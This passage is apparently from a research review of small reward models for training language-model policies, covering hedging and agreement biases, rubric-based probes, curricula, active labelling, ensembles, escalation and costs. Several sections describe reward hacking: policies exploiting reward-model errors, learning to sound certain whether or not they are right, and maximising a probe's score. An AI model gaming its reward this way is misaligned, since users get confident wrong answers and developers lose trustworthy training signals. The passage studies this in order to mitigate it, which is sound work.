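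Of the two Qwen3 models, the smaller one is worse on hedging and much more likely to favor answers that agree with a mistaken user, but both lose about the same amount of accuracy on long answers. The Allen Institute model does worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on both length and agreement, even though it is more than ten times as large. Size helps with some of these biases, but the training data evidently matter at least as much.

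The bias against hedging could do a lot of harm in training. When both answers were wrong, the 0.6-billion-parameter model preferred the hedged one only 2 to 10 per cent of the time, depending on the test. A policy trained on its scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. If the starting policy hedged in one response out of five, it could stop hedging completely at a KL distance of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, from where it started.

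Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged h over responses with a feature, such as hedging, subtracted the average over matched responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that corresponds to the feature. They then removed that direction from every response before the last layer computed the score:

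h − (p · h) p.

The correction cut the average accuracy lost to hedging to less than 2 points in every model. It raised accuracy on long correct answers from 68 to 76 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 56 to 76 per cent for the Allen Institute's model. Removing length, hedging and position effects together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than 1 point. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of their picks only slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies, so it remains unclear how much the correction would delay overoptimization.

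Some biases were harder to remove. All five reward models scored answers differently depending on where the correct option appeared in a list of choices. On maths questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points across the four positions. The correction reduced this only to 16, though it cut the DeBERTa model's from 28 to 4. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations between score and resemblance averaged about 0.1, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model's reached 0.37 for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

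Agreement with the user was hardest to correct, because it is often useful. On one set of tests, the correction made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accept a wrong suggestion 16 per cent of the time, down from 37 per cent. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion also fell, from 57 to 17 per cent.

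## What makes a small reward model good enough to train with?

A small reward model is most likely to be good enough for training when it has a narrow question to answer. In the most favourable experiment so far, a model with 1.7 billion parameters judged science answers one criterion at a time, and a policy more than twice its size improved a great deal when trained on its scores. Other methods change how the reward model learns or send hard cases to a stronger judge. Most of them raise the scores their developers measured, but few experiments go on to train a policy with the improved method and check the policy's answers using human judges or an answer key.

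### One criterion at a time

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split each judgment into small parts. Every prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge reads the prompt, one response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

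reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is a criterion's weight and p is the judge's verdict, either 0 or 1 or a probability in between.

One question asks for the mean time between collisions in a gas, given the molecules' most probable speed and the average distance they travel between collisions. One response divides the distance by the speed without first converting the most probable speed to the average speed. It meets six of seven criteria but scores 0.773, because the criterion it misses carries 23 per cent of the weight. A preference label would record only whether this response was better or worse than another.

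OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels, judging responses on one criterion at a time instead of giving preferences. The main test set has 1,500 science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. Each question has two responses, a reference answer from the original dataset and an answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A second set, PointRubric, has 1,042 general questions with six criteria each and includes some deliberately bad responses. A person checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on PointRubric and agreed with 90.9 per cent of them by weight. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity. The check didn't cover the science rubrics.

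### Three ways to get a verdict out of one model

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to have it write its verdict. Another is to end the prompt where the answer should come and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison with the letters of their multiple-choice questions.

The third way uses the language model's hidden states instead of its output. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token as the model processes a text. Xie and colleagues took one layer's hidden state for the last token of the prompt and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from it. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged, whereas developers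 of a conventional reward model normally train the whole network along with the final layer.

Xie and colleagues report macro-F1 on the science rubrics. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. The F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right and the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met, so it is low if either share is low. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way. If 60 per cent of criteria are met and a judge always answers "met", its accuracy is 60 per cent, but its F1 scores are 0.75 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

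| Size of Qwen3 judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest model with either of the other methods. At 1.7 billion parameters, the written verdicts were far too lenient: in 34 per cent of all decisions they passed a criterion that GPT-4o had rejected, and in 4 per cent they rejected one it had passed. For instance, one criterion required an explanation that fusion turns mass into energy. The written verdict passed a response that only named nuclear fusion as the source of a star's energy, but the probe rejected it.

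The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.71, still well below the probe's 0.84. But the probe isn't always the best method. On PointRubric, the same fine-tuning raised the weighted accuracy of the written verdicts to 90.2 per cent, above the probe's 87.5.

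The probe needs few labels. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 with 100 training questions and 0.83 with 1,000. But some of what it learned may be shallow, because a probe on the first of the model's 28 layers, which has done very little processing of the text, already scored 0.74. The responses came from only two sources, so a probe can raise its score a lot by recognising which source a response came from.

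A test on unfamiliar responses supports that suspicion. Xie and colleagues doubled the number of responses to the 300 test questions by adding answers from two other language models, and the probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 84.3 to 74.6 per cent. Since half of the responses were the original ones, agreement on the new ones must have been about 65 per cent. The written verdicts did worse still, at about 45 per cent. A policy's responses also change during training, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how the judges perform as rewards.

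### Training a policy on the scores

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a policy with GRPO, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no training as an assistant. The policy wrote four responses to each of 1,600 science prompts, and only the judge differed between runs. For these runs they fitted new probes on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o. After 800 training steps, GPT-4o scored each policy's responses to 100 held-out prompts.

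| Judge used as the reward | Final policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Every judge greatly improved the policy. The 8-billion-parameter judge with written verdicts used 25.0 hours of judging time, 10.7 times as much as the 2.3 hours used by the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, but produced a policy with a lower score. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because the judging calls run in parallel and most of the other work takes the same time with either judge.

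The probe's lead of 0.049 is much less certain than the improvement over the starting policy. The lead is about the same size as its standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples. Comparing the results prompt by prompt could be more precise. But each judge had only one training run, and another run might have reversed the order.

GPT-4o also supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores. The probe had learned GPT-4o's preferences, including any biases, while the 8-billion-parameter written judge had not. A policy trained on the probe could therefore score higher by matching those biases without giving better answers. Having people or an unrelated judge score the answers would show how much of the 0.049 remains without this advantage.

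### Did the policy really improve?

The improvement over the starting policy has better support. A member of the research team compared answers from the probe-trained policy and the starting policy on the 100 prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. The reviewer preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 prompts and the starting policy on 6, called 13 ties, and was unsure about 9. The reviewer and GPT-4o both had a preference on 72 prompts and agreed on 69 of them. This comparison didn't include the policy trained on written verdicts, so it provides no evidence about which judge is better.

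On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers, the policy's accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent. This is a valuable check because the answer key doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences, but the gain is about ten questions. Xie and colleagues also tested the labels by having GPT-5 repeat GPT-4o's labelling on 100 existing responses. The two models agreed on 85 per cent of criteria, but this test didn't cover the trained policy's answers.

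None of these checks shows where overoptimization would begin, but the 1.7-billion-parameter probe appears to have begun overrating the policy by step 800. It gave the saved responses from that step an average reward of 0.91, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.64 on the reserved prompts. The gap is large, though the prompts differ and there were only 32 saved responses per judge.

The 8-billion-parameter probe was worse. Its average reward was 1.000, and the standard deviation within each group of four responses averaged 0.0005. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe trained the weakest policy because its scores within a group were too similar for GRPO to compare usefully. But if their GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as the usual version does, it enlarged those tiny differences into full-sized training signals, and many of them were probably noise.

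Overoptimization would produce the same pattern. The saved responses come from late in training, when the policy may already have learned to get the maximum score from this probe. One of the policy's answers repeated a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it 0. Rewards saved from the first steps would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the probe that was most accurate on the fixed test set trained the worst policy, which is another reason to choose a small reward model by trying it in training.

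Xie and colleagues limit their claims to one family of policies and one kind of rubric, and say that dialogue or safety-critical work may need new labels and checks. A probe trained on science rubrics did worse on medical rubrics than a probe trained on medical ones, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 compared with 0.78.

### Easy pairs first

Most small reward models still learn from preference pairs, and the order of the pairs can matter. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that a 70-billion-parameter labeller makes more mistakes on pairs that people also find hard. They therefore train the reward model on easy pairs first and on hard pairs, whose labels are noisier, last.

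The researchers control the difficulty of the pairs when they create them, and they split the data equally across four stages. For the first and easiest stage, they prompt a language model to write one good response and one bad response, so the label is already known. The second stage pairs an ordinary response with a deliberately bad one, and the third pairs an ordinary response with a deliberately good one. The last stage pairs two ordinary responses, and only these pairs need the AI labeller.

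The table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, averaged over three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization). The reward model and the policy start from the same base model.

| Training pairs and their order | 2B models | 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 83% | 88% |
| Four stages, easiest first | 91% | 93% |
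| Four stages, random order | 84% | 86% |
| Four stages, hardest first | 79% | 81% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the order of the stages. When the stages were in random order, the mixture of easy and hard pairs gave about the same results as ordinary pairs. The gain over ordinary pairs was 8 points at 2 billion parameters and about 5 at 32 billion, although the larger policies were already winning 91 per cent of comparisons and had less room to improve.

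The method reduces the number of labels needed but introduces some wrong ones. When the 2-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, GPT-4o judged the supposedly better response to be the worse one in 11 to 15 per cent of middle-stage pairs, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote them. A developer with a small model could avoid most of these errors by having a larger one write the responses, but the pairs would then be off-policy.

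All the win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments and compare each policy with its own starting point. It would be better evidence if people directly compared responses from policies trained with and without the curriculum. It is slightly surprising that ending on the noisiest pairs works so well, because Wu found that wrong labels on close pairs did the most damage. Perhaps wrong labels have less effect on a reward model that has already learned the clear distinctions.

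### Choosing which pairs to label

Instead of reordering pairs, a developer can label only the most informative ones. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule for choosing them. After each batch of labels, the developer computes an estimated margin for every unlabelled pair and an interval around it. A pair is worth labelling if the interval includes zero, because the reward model can't yet be confident which response is better. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

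(half-width of the interval) − (size of the estimated margin).

Here are three invented pairs.

| Pair | Estimated margin | Half-width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair B. Choosing by greatest uncertainty alone would pick pair A, even though it is already clear which of its responses is better, and choosing by smallest margin alone would pick pair C, which is close to a tie and already well measured.

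They prove that, in a simple case, their rule can need far fewer labels than a method that always reduces the greatest uncertainty. Suppose each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and every margin is 1 except for one small margin ε. The uncertainty method needs a number of labels that grows like d/ε², because it keeps returning to pairs it could already rank. With their rule, the number grows like d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the uncertainty method needs 10,000 labels and their rule needs 200.

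The gains are smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun trained a linear layer on the frozen hidden states of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using human labels from HH-RLHF in batches of 50. Choosing pairs with their rule led to higher accuracy than five other methods, including random choice. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, two larger reward models generally gave higher scores to the picks of the model trained with their rule, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They leave open whether a policy trained with that reward model would be better.

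The method is less useful with AI labels, because a developer can afford many more of them and the rule selects close pairs, on which AI labellers are probably least reliable. The theory assumes that each label is an independent random draw, so asking about a pair repeatedly gradually reveals the true preference. But an AI labeller with a consistent bias would give the same wrong answer every time. The rule seems more useful for choosing which pairs should get expensive labels, such as those from people with search tools.

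### Feedback on the model's own judgments

A small judge that writes out its reasoning can learn from a teacher in more detail. Raychev and colleagues' small judge improved little when trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, perhaps because it never practised recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning helped much more, but it gives the judge only one piece of feedback for an explanation that may be thousands of words long.

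Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, combine features of both. The student judge writes its own explanation and verdict, and a teacher then gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote. The feedback for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the feedback is +1.10, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gave it 0.4, the feedback is −2.08. This method is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from text it wrote.

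Su and colleagues first trained three specialist teachers, for maths, code and safety, and used the matching one for each pair. Explanations of maths pairs were long and made up 63 per cent of all tokens, so they reweighted the feedback to stop maths from dominating. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also gave each teacher a list of criteria that the student didn't get, which raised average accuracy by 1.7 points.

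With one of the two base models, the student averaged 79.5 per cent on twelve tests, about the same as the three specialists averaged on their own subjects (79.1). A judge trained on all three subjects at once by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 2 to 6 points lower than the student on the main benchmarks.

The result applies only indirectly to small reward models. The teachers and the student all have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model, so the experiment merges skills rather than passing them from a large model to a small one. The method also needs four training runs on 16 high-end GPUs, and the finished judge writes about 4,400 tokens per comparison, while a reward model that only outputs a score writes none. Su and colleagues' evidence is benchmark accuracy, which is a poor predictor of how good a policy trained with the judge will be.

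### Several small reward models

A developer can also train several small reward models and combine their scores, which averages out errors they don't share. If each model's error has variance v and the errors of any two models have correlation c, the average of k models has error variance

v × (c + (1 − c)/k).

Suppose v is half the variance of true quality, as in the earlier example where two-thirds of a rise in score was real. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 89 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 76 per cent with four models and can't exceed 80 per cent however many are added.

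Reward models trained on one labeller's preferences share that labeller's consistent mistakes, so their errors are probably far from independent. Scoring with four models also takes four times as much computation as scoring with one of the same size. Four models with 1.7 billion parameters each need nearly as much computation as one with 8 billion, and in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 4 points higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

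A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score, so that a response needs a good score from every model. If three models give one response 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6, and another 3.0, 2.5 and −1.0, both average 1.5, but their lowest scores are 1.4 and −1.0. The developer first has to subtract each model's average score for the prompt. Otherwise, the lowest score could always come from whichever model gives lower scores overall.

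Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested cautious rules for combining reward models in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. The rules almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that combining models helped, especially if the models had been pretrained separately, but that policies still exploited errors common to all of them. Both results are old, but shared errors are a particular concern for reward models trained on one AI labeller's preferences.

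### Passing close cases to a stronger judge

A stronger judge can correct errors that all the small models share. To keep the cost down, the developer uses the small reward model for most pairs and sends the stronger judge only the pairs whose two scores are closest.

Suppose the small model ranks 80 per cent of all pairs correctly but only 55 per cent of the closest tenth, and a stronger judge ranks 75 per cent of that tenth correctly. Sending the closest tenth to the judge raises overall accuracy by 2 points, to 82 per cent. If the judge ranks 88 per cent of all pairs correctly, sending it a random tenth would add only 0.8 points. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that sending uncertain pairs to the judge beat sending random ones at the same cost, and also improved the trained policy.

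Sending only narrow-margin pairs to a stronger judge depends on the small model's margins being narrow when it is wrong. A reward model that heavily penalizes hedging will score a confident wrong answer far above a hedged correct one, and that pair will never be sent to the judge. A policy learns to exploit such errors. Sending a small random sample of wide-margin pairs as well would at least reveal the problem.

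### What the choices cost

Xie and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of costs. Labelling 500 responses with GPT-4o cost them about $2.43, or half a cent each. By step 800 their policy had generated 25,600 responses, and scoring these with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe had taken 2.2 hours, excluding validation. Suppose the probe runs on one GPU at $2 an hour. If the responses are treated as 12,800 pairs, escalating 10 per cent means sending 1,280 pairs, or 2,560 responses, to GPT-4o.

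| Source of the reward | 25,600 responses | 1 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| Small scorer, including its labels | $7 | $177 |
| Small scorer, escalating 10% of pairs | $19 | $663 |
| GPT-4o scores everything | $124 | $4,860 |

The small scorer becomes cheaper than direct scoring after about 520 responses, which this policy generated in its first 17 training steps. Almost all the extra cost of escalation comes from calling the stronger judge, so it grows in proportion to the share of pairs escalated. The savings would be larger with a judge that reasons at length, because it would cost more than GPT-4o did here.

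$124 is not much money for an experiment of this size, though. A developer with one short run to do who trusts the labeller more than the small model has little financial reason to train the small model. The case for training one is stronger in long or repeated runs. Xie and colleagues add that an outside provider can change or withdraw its model, which makes a run hard to reproduce.

### When to skip the small reward model

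In an early experiment by Lee and colleagues, direct scoring by the labeller led to better summaries than a reward model did, which suggests that distilling the labeller's preferences into a reward model can lose information. To get finer scores than whole numbers, they averaged the ratings from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the labeller gave it.

Xie and colleagues' later result shows that a bigger model isn't necessarily a better direct judge. A policy trained on verdicts written by their untrained 8-billion-parameter model did no better than one trained with the small probe. But that model was a much weaker judge than GPT-4o, which labelled the probe's training data. They didn't train a policy directly on GPT-4o's scores, so their result doesn't show how much worse the probe is for training than GPT-4o itself.

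A developer can also train the policy without a reward, by having it imitate a strong model's responses. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this often works better. Developers at the time commonly fine-tuned a policy on responses from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then used feedback from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of the feedback step came from GPT-4 being stronger than the model that wrote the responses. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone gave better results than the two-step procedure.

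The objection still applies to newer work. The science dataset that Xie and colleagues used includes a reference answer for each question, but they didn't compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning the policy on those answers, which would have taken less compute. Their starting policy had no training as an assistant, so fine-tuning alone might have produced much of the rise from 0.232.

On-policy distillation has since made imitation more attractive, because the teacher corrects the policy's own text instead of supplying finished examples. Su and colleagues list recent models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and GLM that were trained this way. The method requires the teacher's probability for every token, which a developer can get from an open model but usually not from a commercial service that returns only text.

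Imitation also needs a teacher that writes better responses than the policy. As the policy catches up, it learns less from the teacher's examples, but a reward can still help if recognising a good response is easier than writing one. A small reward model is therefore most useful when the policy already writes about as well as any teacher the developer can use, but its mistakes are also hardest to catch then. Xie and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy was far from that level.
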